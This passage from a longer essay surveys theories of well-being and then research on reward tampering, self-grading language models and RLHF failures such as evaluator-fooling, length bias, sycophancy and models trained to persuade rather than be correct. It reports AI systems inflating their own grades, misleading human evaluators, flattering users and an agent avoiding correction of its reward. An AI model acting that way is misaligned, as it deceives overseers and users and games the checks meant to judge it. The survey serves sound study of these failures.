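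The alternative is to use the desires the person has afterwards. Suppose someone could acquire a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. With either desire, the person would prefer the life that fulfils it, so something else has to break the tie, and the obvious candidate is feasibility. If the chance of getting to Mars is one in a million and the chance of learning woodwork is nine in ten, woodworking is the better desire to acquire. But by the same rule, the desire machine's desires are even better, because it supplies only desires that the world has already fulfilled, and their chance of fulfilment is 100%.

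A desire theorist could try to avoid this by judging changes to a person's desires by how coherent the resulting set is. Wanting both a thing and its opposite is incoherent, for instance, as is wanting an end without the means to it. On this view, people should start from the desires they have and change them in small steps that make the whole set more coherent. The machine replaces too many desires at once, so entering it would be irrational even if the new desires were perfectly consistent.

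Forrester has three objections to this reply:

- When people make their beliefs coherent, observation keeps supplying new information that ties the beliefs to the world. It is unclear what could play the same role for desires. Dale Dorsey has proposed using people's judgements of lives they have actually lived, but someone in the desire machine would judge that life to be excellent.
- Coherence is a poor guide to which changes are appropriate. An adult's desires are not just a tidier version of a five-year-old's, and someone with no desires at all is perfectly coherent. So was Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia, given his other desires.
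- The reply shows at most that a person should not enter the machine. Someone who had spent their whole life in it would still have more fulfilled desires than someone outside, and so, on a desire theory, more well-being.

The last of these seems the most damaging, because a theory of well-being should determine whether the life in the machine is worse, not only whether choosing it is rational. Another reply is that people benefit only from the fulfilment of desires they already have, so creating a desire and then fulfilling it does them no good. This would handle the case of the machine, but it is hard to reconcile with ordinary life. Heathwood (2019) points out in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that we do people a favour when we introduce them to a food or a hobby that they come to love.

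### Weighting desires by what deserves them

Forrester proposes treating desires more like fears and beliefs. A belief is fitting if it is true, and a fear is fitting if its object could do harm. If a desire represents its object as good, then it is fitting to the extent that the object is worth desiring. The satisfaction of a more fitting desire adds more to well-being. Leaving aside how strong the desires are, a person's well-being is then

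*W* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ,

where each *f* is the fittingness of one satisfied desire. People who have entered the machine want all the injustice in the world, as well as their own inactivity. These desires are unfitting, so their satisfaction adds little or nothing.

The weights need not be the same for everyone, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner to want it. But the proposal still judges a person's desires by a standard independent of what they happen to want, so it gives up the idea that those desires settle what is good for them. Forrester accepts this as necessary for a convincing answer.

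It is less clear that weighting is enough. The machine makes people want everything that happens, so it gives them a huge number of satisfied desires. Suppose that someone has 60 satisfied desires before entering, with an average fittingness of 0.8, for a total of 48. If the machine raises the number to 10,000, an average of only 0.01 gives a total of 100, so entering still scores higher. Many of the new desires would also be quite fitting, since good things happen in the world as well as bad ones. To imply that entering is worse, the theory probably needs a further rule, such as a limit on how much desires about distant events can contribute, or a penalty for having no projects of one's own.

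### Wanting less when the world offers less

The desire machine is hypothetical, but people often adjust their desires to what they can get, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable in which a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A person who succeeds in adapting gets everything they want, but Heathwood notes that their situation still seems unfortunate in a way that a desire theory may be unable to explain.

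Knowing that a preference is adaptive does not settle whether the person is badly off. Children who stop wanting to be astronauts and take up something else have usually lost nothing important. Elster distinguished the fox's adjustment, which the fox doesn't notice, from a deliberate effort to form desires one can live with. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has also argued against assuming that disabled people who say they are content have merely lowered their expectations.

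This difficulty especially affects surveys of life satisfaction, which typically ask people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives from 0 to 10. Someone can answer 8 because their life has improved or because they have stopped expecting it to improve. The philosopher Dan Haybron has also objected to treating life satisfaction as well-being because people who say they are satisfied may mean only that their life is good enough.

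In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant considers the theory that well-being is just a person's own judgement of how their life is going. Plant argues that this is a desire theory that counts only global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole. On this theory, deciding that your life is going as well as possible makes it true. Plant calls this automaximisation and claims to have done it as a precaution.

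Some defenders of the theory would add conditions. The philosopher L. W. Sumner requires the judgement to be informed and to be the person's own, not the result of manipulation. Plant replies that these conditions do not restrict which reasons a person may use in judging their life. Someone could be well informed, think independently and still decide that their life is perfect because two is a prime number. Forbidding such reasons would require a standard of a good life other than the person's judgement, and the theory rules that out.

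Plant recognises that this objection is weaker against life satisfaction *measures*. The question takes people 30 seconds or less to answer, compared with about 40 minutes for going through the previous day and scoring each episode. The answers probably contain useful information, since most theories broadly agree about which lives go better. But that assumes people answer sincerely and have no reason to raise the number. If a government wanted only a higher average, it could skip the expensive work on health and income and encourage people to judge their present lives more generously. One could predict this shortcut from the survey question alone, because it lets people choose their own standard.

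### Rats that pressed a lever

The experience machine has a rough counterpart in the laboratory. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to give themselves a brief electric current. When the electrode was in the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain, rats pressed hundreds of times an hour, and they soon stopped when the experimenters turned off the current. The current alone produced the behaviour that food or water normally produces, which is why researchers also call reward tampering in artificial agents "wireheading".

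The lever-pressing shows only that the current made the rats press again, though many people concluded that the rats were feeling intense pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge later argued that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain. Berridge and colleagues judged liking by rats' faces, since a rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter. Electrical stimulation of another brain area could make rats eat eagerly without making them seem to like the taste better. Rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, would not seek food but still licked their lips when they tasted sugar.

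If this applies to the lever, Olds and Milner's rats may have been worse off than anyone in Nozick's machine. They may have felt little satisfaction and fulfilled no desire for anything in the outside world, and had only a strong urge that the current kept renewing. The experiment alone cannot settle this, because it measured only lever pressing.

Heathwood draws a related distinction between two senses of desire. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, so anything they do voluntarily is something they wanted to do. In the other sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them, and they tend to look forward to it with some enthusiasm. Someone who gives up an afternoon in the countryside to comfort a gloomy acquaintance wants to comfort the acquaintance in the behavioural sense, but is attracted to the afternoon in the countryside.

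The distinction helps desire theories handle some awkward cases. Warren Quinn imagines a man in a state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees. Parfit imagines offering to make you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure. You would wake each morning with an intense desire for it, which you could fulfil at once from a free and endless supply. If fulfilling any desire benefits you, the addiction makes your life better. Heathwood counts only genuine attraction, so neither turning on radios nor taking the drug benefits the person unless it has some appeal for them.

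In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood connects this with Berridge's work and suggests that wanting without liking involves merely behavioural desire. The match is not exact, because Berridge's rats showed liking for a taste already in their mouths, whereas a person can be attracted to something they have never had. But in both cases, behaviour is an unreliable sign of what the rat or person finds appealing.

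That matters for anyone who measures welfare by people's choices, as economists often do. Choices are easier to observe than enthusiasm, but Heathwood remarks that a theory is not shown to be true by making welfare easier to measure. Heathwood also imagines a being that has goals but does not care about them, and that wins at chess with as little feeling as IBM's computer Deep Blue. In Heathwood's view, winning would not benefit this being, because losing would not bother it.

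Requiring genuine attraction does not solve the problem of the desire machine, however. Unlike the man with the radios, the people who come out of the machine are really pleased by the world, so their desires count by Heathwood's test.

### Three points of separation

A person can score high on a measure of satisfaction without having a good life. This can happen when something supplies the experience directly, as in Nozick's machine, or when the person's standards fall to match their circumstances, as with adaptive preferences and, in the extreme, the desire machine. It can also happen when the person gets exactly what they wanted but wanted the wrong thing.

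In Heathwood's example of a wrong desire, someone longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that they have become severely allergic to cherries. Many desire theorists would count only what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. Heathwood thinks this unnecessary, because the simple theory already implies that eating the pie is bad overall. Eating it fulfils one desire but frustrates many others, such as the desire not to feel ill.

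Desire theories can't always avoid odd results by counting only informed desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all the options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she has no neurosis, a desire theorist has to accept that this is the best life for her. An objective list theorist can say that it lacks friendship, achievement or whatever else is on the list, even if she never misses them.

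The theories therefore disagree about which separations are losses:

| What happened | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list theory | Life satisfaction theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something supplied the experience directly | No loss | A loss if the person wanted the real thing | A loss if the list includes real achievement or friendship | No loss, unless the judgement must be informed |
| The standard fell | No loss if the person feels as good | No loss on the simple version; a loss if fittingness counts | A loss if the person goes without something on the list | No loss, unless the judgement must be the person's own |
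| The desire was for the wrong thing | A loss only if it brings less pleasure or more pain | A loss if it frustrates other desires or rests on ignorance | A loss if it crowds out something on the list | No loss if the person still approves of their life |

The three also differ in what an outsider would have to know to detect them. An outsider can discover that an experience has no real cause by checking the world, for example to see whether the novel exists. Checking the world won't reveal a lowered standard, but a record of what the person used to want might. A wrong desire is the hardest to detect, because the mathematician wants to count grass, counts it and is glad to have done so. Only someone with an independent view of what is worth wanting could say that anything had gone wrong.

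## Agents that can set their own reward signal

Reward tampering, or wireheading, means raising the reward by changing the rule that computes it or what its sensor reads. An artificial agent may be able to do this if its actions can affect the sensor or the program that produces its reward. Olds and Milner's rats were in a similar position, since they could stimulate their own brains, but only because the experimenters had wired a lever to an electrode. The boat in CoastRunners did not tamper with its reward, since the game really awarded every point it collected.

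### Changing the rule or changing its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two forms of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a number. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, so a capable agent could in principle rewrite its own score. An agent can instead falsify the reward function's input. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stops driving.

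The paper illustrates both forms with a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designers want only diamonds. In one version, one square sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond. Stepping on either square switches its value between −1 and +1. The highest-scoring policy sets both to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area. In another version, the reward depends on the four squares that the agent's camera can see, and visiting a certain square sticks a picture of a diamond on the lens. The highest-scoring policy fills the view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

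Mathematically, the squares that hold the reward values are part of the environment, and an agent that steps on them is collecting reward like any other agent. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by what the designers assumed would not happen, which makes it hard to detect from the reward alone.

They also describe agents that would have no incentive to tamper with the reward function. One such agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, so changing the function would not make any future look better. But if it also considers how a new function would alter its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one, even from its designers. When the grid starts with values that wrongly favour rocks, this agent avoids the user who would correct those values and gathers rocks. A version that ignores the effect on its later behaviour accepts the correction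 and gathers diamonds.

### What an ideal maximiser would do

The prediction that reward maximisers will tamper comes from theoretical work on ideal agents. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations, including its reward, before it receives them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent assigns probability *p* to its environment containing such a box, and expects to earn an average reward of *r* without using it.

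If the agent tries to use the box, its expected reward is at least *p*. If it does not, its expected reward is at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even assuming it gets the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once *p* exceeds 1 / (2 − *r*). This threshold is two thirds for an agent that gets 0.5 honestly and about 91% for one that gets 0.9, so an agent that is doing well needs to be more confident that the box exists.

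Ring and Orseau argue that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their observations would also use the box, because they too can succeed by controlling what they observe. An agent built to gain knowledge would not use the box consistently, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program would try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one would alter its sensor to always report a win. They compare this with Nozick's experience machine, which a reward maximiser would enter but an agent that valued the state of the world would not.

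In a small simulation, an agent chose among 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. One setting reported the reward accurately, one reversed it, one always reported −3 and one always reported the maximum, 3. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the setting that always reported 3. This confirms the calculation, but the agent already had a model of what every choice would lead to, so it did not have to discover the faulty sensor by trial and error.

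Everitt and colleagues make a more cautious general prediction, that a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an incentive to tamper with its reward function. Their causal diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. For example, a diagram may allow for an incentive to change the reward function, but the agent gains nothing by changing it if every state already gets the maximum reward.

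### When tampering beats every honest action

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that tampering is optimal under three assumptions. A tampering action is always available, it always earns the maximum reward of 1, and no honest action earns more than some amount *r* below 1 on average. With a discount factor γ, the proof has three steps:

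1. An agent that tampers at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1 / (1 − γ). No policy can earn more, because no step can pay more than 1.
2. An agent that acts honestly once, and then does as well as possible, earns at most *r* + γ / (1 − γ).
3. The first total equals 1 + γ / (1 − γ), so tampering immediately is better by at least 1 − *r*.

If γ is 0.9 and honest work yields 0.75 per step, constant tampering yields a total of 10 points after discounting, and a single honest action reduces this to at most 9.75. Most of the conclusion is built into the assumptions, which make tampering the highest-reward action at every step. Designers can still use the lemma as a checklist of assumptions to test against a particular system.

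Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. In the Control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, its own grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

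Grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average true score. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation reached about 0.92 on summarisation and about 0.20 on film reviews. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. In the Honest condition, inflation on summarisation was about 0.55, so linking the grade to the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92.

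Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make tampering more attractive because honest work has a lower expected reward. Much of the difference between tasks may have a simpler explanation. No grade can exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the true score, and a model that mostly answers correctly has little room to inflate its grade. The true score for summaries measured word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary that used different words could score low, which left more room for inflation.

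Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. But a correct answer earned nothing extra in that condition. The lemma predicts a grade of 1 and makes no prediction about the answer, so Mistral may have kept answering correctly just because training gave it no incentive to stop.

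Language models sometimes tamper with an input even without training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models text versions of simple grid games. In one game, the observed reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, and the agent can interfere with its own view of them. GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 points of observed reward but only 3.4 on the hidden measure of real watering. Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned 5.0 on both, so not every model exploited the opportunity to tamper. Confusion may explain some of GPT-5-mini's gap, because the prompts did not explain the aim of the game and its observed reward was far below the maximum of about 55.

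### A reward with a ceiling

Limiting the reward available from tampering is one way to discourage it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with a reward modelled loosely on hunger, in which needs grow over time and the agent is rewarded for relieving them. The lemma does not apply to this reward, because an agent cannot keep getting the maximum by tampering.

The agents worked in two simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. An agent that succeeds on step *t* of a possible *T* receives a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, and an agent that fails receives nothing.

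To help the agents learn, Metoyer added a reward for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows by a small amount *g* at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door takes the corresponding need to zero. The total drive is the sum of the squared needs,

*D* = *h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃²,

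and the extra reward at each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Over an episode, the rewards add up to

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ,

where *t* is now the last step. Every drive between the first and the last cancels, much as potential-based bonuses cancel around a loop. Since the drive cannot be negative, no policy can earn more than 0.75. With discounting, the total becomes

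*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + … + γᵗ⁻²*D*ₜ₋₁) − γᵗ⁻¹*D*ₜ.

Everything after *D*₀ is subtracted and none of it can be negative, so the limit is still 0.75.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Everitt and colleagues would call this input tampering, because it changes the reward function's inputs (the needs) and not the function itself. The limit still holds, since zero is a possible value of the drive. An agent that resets its needs on the first step gets a reward of 0.75 at once, and later resets only recover the reward it has lost as its needs grew.

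An agent that never solves the task can therefore earn at most 0.75. An agent that presses once and then solves DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, earns about another 0.98 before discounting. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that the best routes to the goal with the reset earned at least 1.46 after discounting, nearly twice the most an agent can earn without solving the task. Metoyer ran this check after the experiments, but a separate calculation on a smaller grid supported the result. The best policy there pressed once or twice and then went to the goal, and access to the reset raised its total reward by only 0.012 to 0.048.

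### What the agents learned

On this analysis, the reset should have made almost no difference. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using 20 random seeds for each setting. A run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, 20 of 20 runs solved it without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

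The extra reward, which depended on the agent's needs, helped until agents could tamper with it. In one DoorKey setting, 11 of 20 runs solved the task with the task reward alone, and 20 of 20 solved it with the extra reward. Only 1 of 20 solved it when agents also had a reset that let them relieve their own needs.

When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they collected 93–96% of the 0.75 limit. In training, they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%, and usually wandered until time ran out. They received reward without solving the task, but their total reward was less than half of what solving it would have earned.

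In all four DoorKey settings, the trained agents' choices remained close to random. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset on about 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6–10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19–27% when needs grew faster. Metoyer concludes that they had failed to learn the task and had only adjusted how often they pressed. That is a safer description than saying that they had learned to tamper, and it would be misleading to compare them with rats that could not stop pressing a lever.

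### Charging for the reset

Metoyer next subtracted a penalty for each press in DoorKey with slow-growing needs. The second column gives the best policy on the smaller grid, where pressing stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 0.0114.

| Price per press | What the best policy does | Trained agents that solved the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Presses once and solves | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
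| 0.01 | Presses once and solves | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | Solves without pressing | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | Solves without pressing | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for the agents to learn the task, though more slowly than agents without a reset. The formula suggests why 0.01 was too small. In these runs each need grew by 1/160 per step, so 16 steps after a reset the three needs are at most 0.1 each and the drive is at most 0.03. Pressing again then gains up to 0.03, which is more than 0.01 but less than 0.1. Metoyer did not test penalties between those two values.

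The best policy solved the task at every penalty, so it predicted the trained agents' behaviour poorly at penalties of 0 and 0.01 but well at 0.1 and 1. Metoyer made the opposite mistake and underestimated the agents. After seeing them fail when a reset carried no penalty, Metoyer predicted that at a penalty of 0.1 about 17 of 20 would keep tampering and only 3 would solve the task. In fact, all 20 solved it, though 7 still pressed at least once per episode.

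### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments and reported all of them, grouped into 23 hypotheses, nine of which failed. The dates of the predictions come from Metoyer's own records, but the number of reported failures makes selective reporting less of a worry. Metoyer correctly predicted that the reset would displace the task, but underestimated the effect in KeyCorridor, expecting 6 of 20 runs to succeed when none did.

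Several of the failures concerned a different exploit, which appeared in DoorKey without the reset. Some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, relieving the same need each time, which Metoyer calls farming. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents farmed, but at 1/160 none did. Farming was a poor way to earn reward, as was ignoring the task in favour of the reset. While the agents handled the key, their other two needs rose almost to the maximum, so at the fastest growth rate they lost more than a point of the extra reward per episode.

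Metoyer tried to predict farming with a formula for how much reward a loop of dropping and re-grabbing would save. The formula combined the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the extra reward into a single index of the incentive to farm. Only the growth rate affected farming as predicted. Lowering the discount factor cut the index by more than half, and Metoyer expected at most 2 of 10 agents to farm, but 7 did, the same number as before. In a test with slower growth, Metoyer raised the extra reward enough to restore the index. Between 2 and 8 agents should then have farmed, but none did.

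Another hypothesis was that agents became stuck in farming before they first found the goal. If so, starting them in the goal room early in training should have reduced farming. Metoyer expected at most 4 of 20 agents to farm after this change, but 10 did, compared with 9 without it. Farming also did not carry over to the second world. Metoyer predicted that 12 of 20 agents would farm in KeyCorridor with fast-growing needs, but none were farming at the end of training, although many had picked up the key repeatedly early on before stopping.

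### Why the learner missed the best policy

Metoyer proposes an explanation for the agents' failure with the reset but does not test it. An agent acting at random presses about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75. It can then learn little from the extra reward except when to press. Each press is rewarded immediately, whereas a near-random agent seldom reaches the goal, so the frequent small rewards may keep the agent from learning from the rare large one.

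The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal, half of them within about 27,000 of their two million steps. But of the 77 that reached it and ended in failure, only 7 (9%) had begun to learn the task before getting worse, while Metoyer had expected at least 20%. Most had evidently reached the goal by chance and never learned to return to it.

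Another likely cause is that the reset removes nearly all the reward for the intermediate steps meant to lead the agent to the goal. Under the reward formula, opening the door at the start of an episode relieves a need of 0.5 and earns about 0.25. Ten steps after a reset, with slow growth, the same need is only about 0.06 and opening the door earns about 0.004. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents in KeyCorridor solved the task in all 20 runs without any extra reward. There, the reset must also have interfered with learning.

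The result may also depend on the learning algorithm. Metoyer used PPO with a small bonus for varied behaviour, and the agents' behaviour ended up close to maximally varied. Metoyer did not change this bonus, so a different setting might prevent the failure in some runs. Çağatan and Zhao varied a similar bonus when training language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on their grid games, but the models still settled on strategies that earned high reward locally before finding the safer ones. In at least one of those games, however, the exploit also earned more of the reward that training maximised.

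Calculating the best policy correctly showed that agents had almost nothing to gain from the reset, but it was the wrong calculation for a forecaster because it did not show that having the reset could make them fail at the task. It would have been more useful to run an untrained agent with the reset and measure how much of the 0.75 it collected. Metoyer did not do this, but the near-random policies at the end of training suggest that the agent would have collected most of it.

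## Chatbots trained on human approval

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind used people's preferences to train simulated robots, including one meant to grasp objects. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how this robot instead placed its claw between the camera and the object, so the people judging it thought it was holding the object.

These evaluators saw a flat picture with few clues to depth, so a claw in front of an object looked much like a claw around it. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the exploit before training. Hovering is probably also easier to learn than grasping, since the claw only has to reach the right place. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

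### From ratings to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, explain the method. A person watches two clips of the agent, each lasting one or two seconds, and chooses the better one. A reward model gives each clip a score *R*, and the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is taken to be

*P*(A preferred) = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B)).

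If two clips have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's actual choices. For a chatbot, people compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips.

Approval is much easier to collect than evidence of benefit. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot for advice about an illness may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

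In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score it gets in training. A policy can exploit a difference between the score and people's approval, or between their approval and correctness.

Christiano and colleagues found that the score could stop matching people's approval in the video game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept the same rally going endlessly. They could prevent this by asking people about newer clips throughout training. More comparisons would not have fixed the claw, because the evaluators would have kept approving of it.

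### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of what chatbots learned from preference training was to write longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on a technical question-and-answer site (Stack), and automatically generated comparisons of conversations (RLCD). Training on WebGPT lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words).

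To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Almost none of the reward gain on WebGPT remained.

| Preference data | How often the longer answer was preferred | Correlation between length and the reward model's score | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
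| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by length. On WebGPT, the resulting answers beat the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Language models imitating human annotators judged the answers and may have favoured long ones. But choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, so training with the length rule must have changed more than the length of the answers.

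A forecaster using only the first column of figures would have correctly predicted longer answers in all three cases, but would have judged WebGPT the least vulnerable when it was the most. Stack is partly a special case, because its answers were already near the maximum length, but WebGPT also depended more on length than RLCD did.

Singhal and colleagues trace the problem to the reward models, which had difficulty learning most comparisons and relied on a few easy ones in which the longer answer was usually preferred. When they rebalanced the WebGPT data by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Testing the reward model would therefore have been more informative than counting how often people chose the longer answer.

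The experiment does not show that users lost anything, because a longer answer can be more useful. The models were small by today's standards, but a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still lists verbosity among the superficial features that training amplifies, along with agreement, politeness and formatting.

### Agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, which are now obsolete. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

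Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, to find out whether those preferences encouraged this. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also favoured truthful answers, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

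People rewarded both agreement and truth, so training had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to tailor its feedback to users' opinions and to repeat their mistakes. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so approval training cannot be its only cause.

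*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), gives a more qualified picture. It points out that agreement is often appropriate, since users are often right. The study examined three sets of human preferences and recorded whether the preferred answer agreed with the user more or less than the alternative did. The last column gives the difference between "more" and "less" when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships.

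| Preference data | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers imagining they had asked the question) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (people rating answers to their own questions) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators from five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

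Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple theory that human feedback teaches flattery because raters generally prefer agreement. But even a weak preference may matter a great deal after training. Excluding ties, the preferred answer agreed more in 59% of the HH-RLHF pairs, a preference about as strong as the one for length that Singhal and colleagues saw training amplify. The Meta team did not train models on these preferences, so it is unclear how much training would amplify the preference for agreement.

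They did train a small model on scores from an AI grader. Another model wrote the grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness, that the team had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The difference was in the expected direction for all 20 values, but smaller than the rules might have suggested.

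### Persuasion without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes its answers better or only more convincing. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. In both tasks, people earned more for correct decisions.

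The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one based on general chatbot preferences and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after training |
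|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators' 58.5% error rate was higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

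Before training, the models often defended wrong answers with irrelevant evidence or contradicted themselves. Afterwards, they invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so a lack of effort does not explain the evaluators' mistakes. Models trained on actual correctness misled people much less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

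The programming exploit was predictable from the pilot study. If evaluators check a program with two or three simple tests, a model can win their approval by writing programs that pass simple tests, even if they fail harder ones. The drop in readability would have been harder to predict, because the reward did not measure readability. These were again 7-billion-parameter models, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. A more capable model might answer more questions correctly, but it might also argue more convincingly for its wrong answers.

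### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

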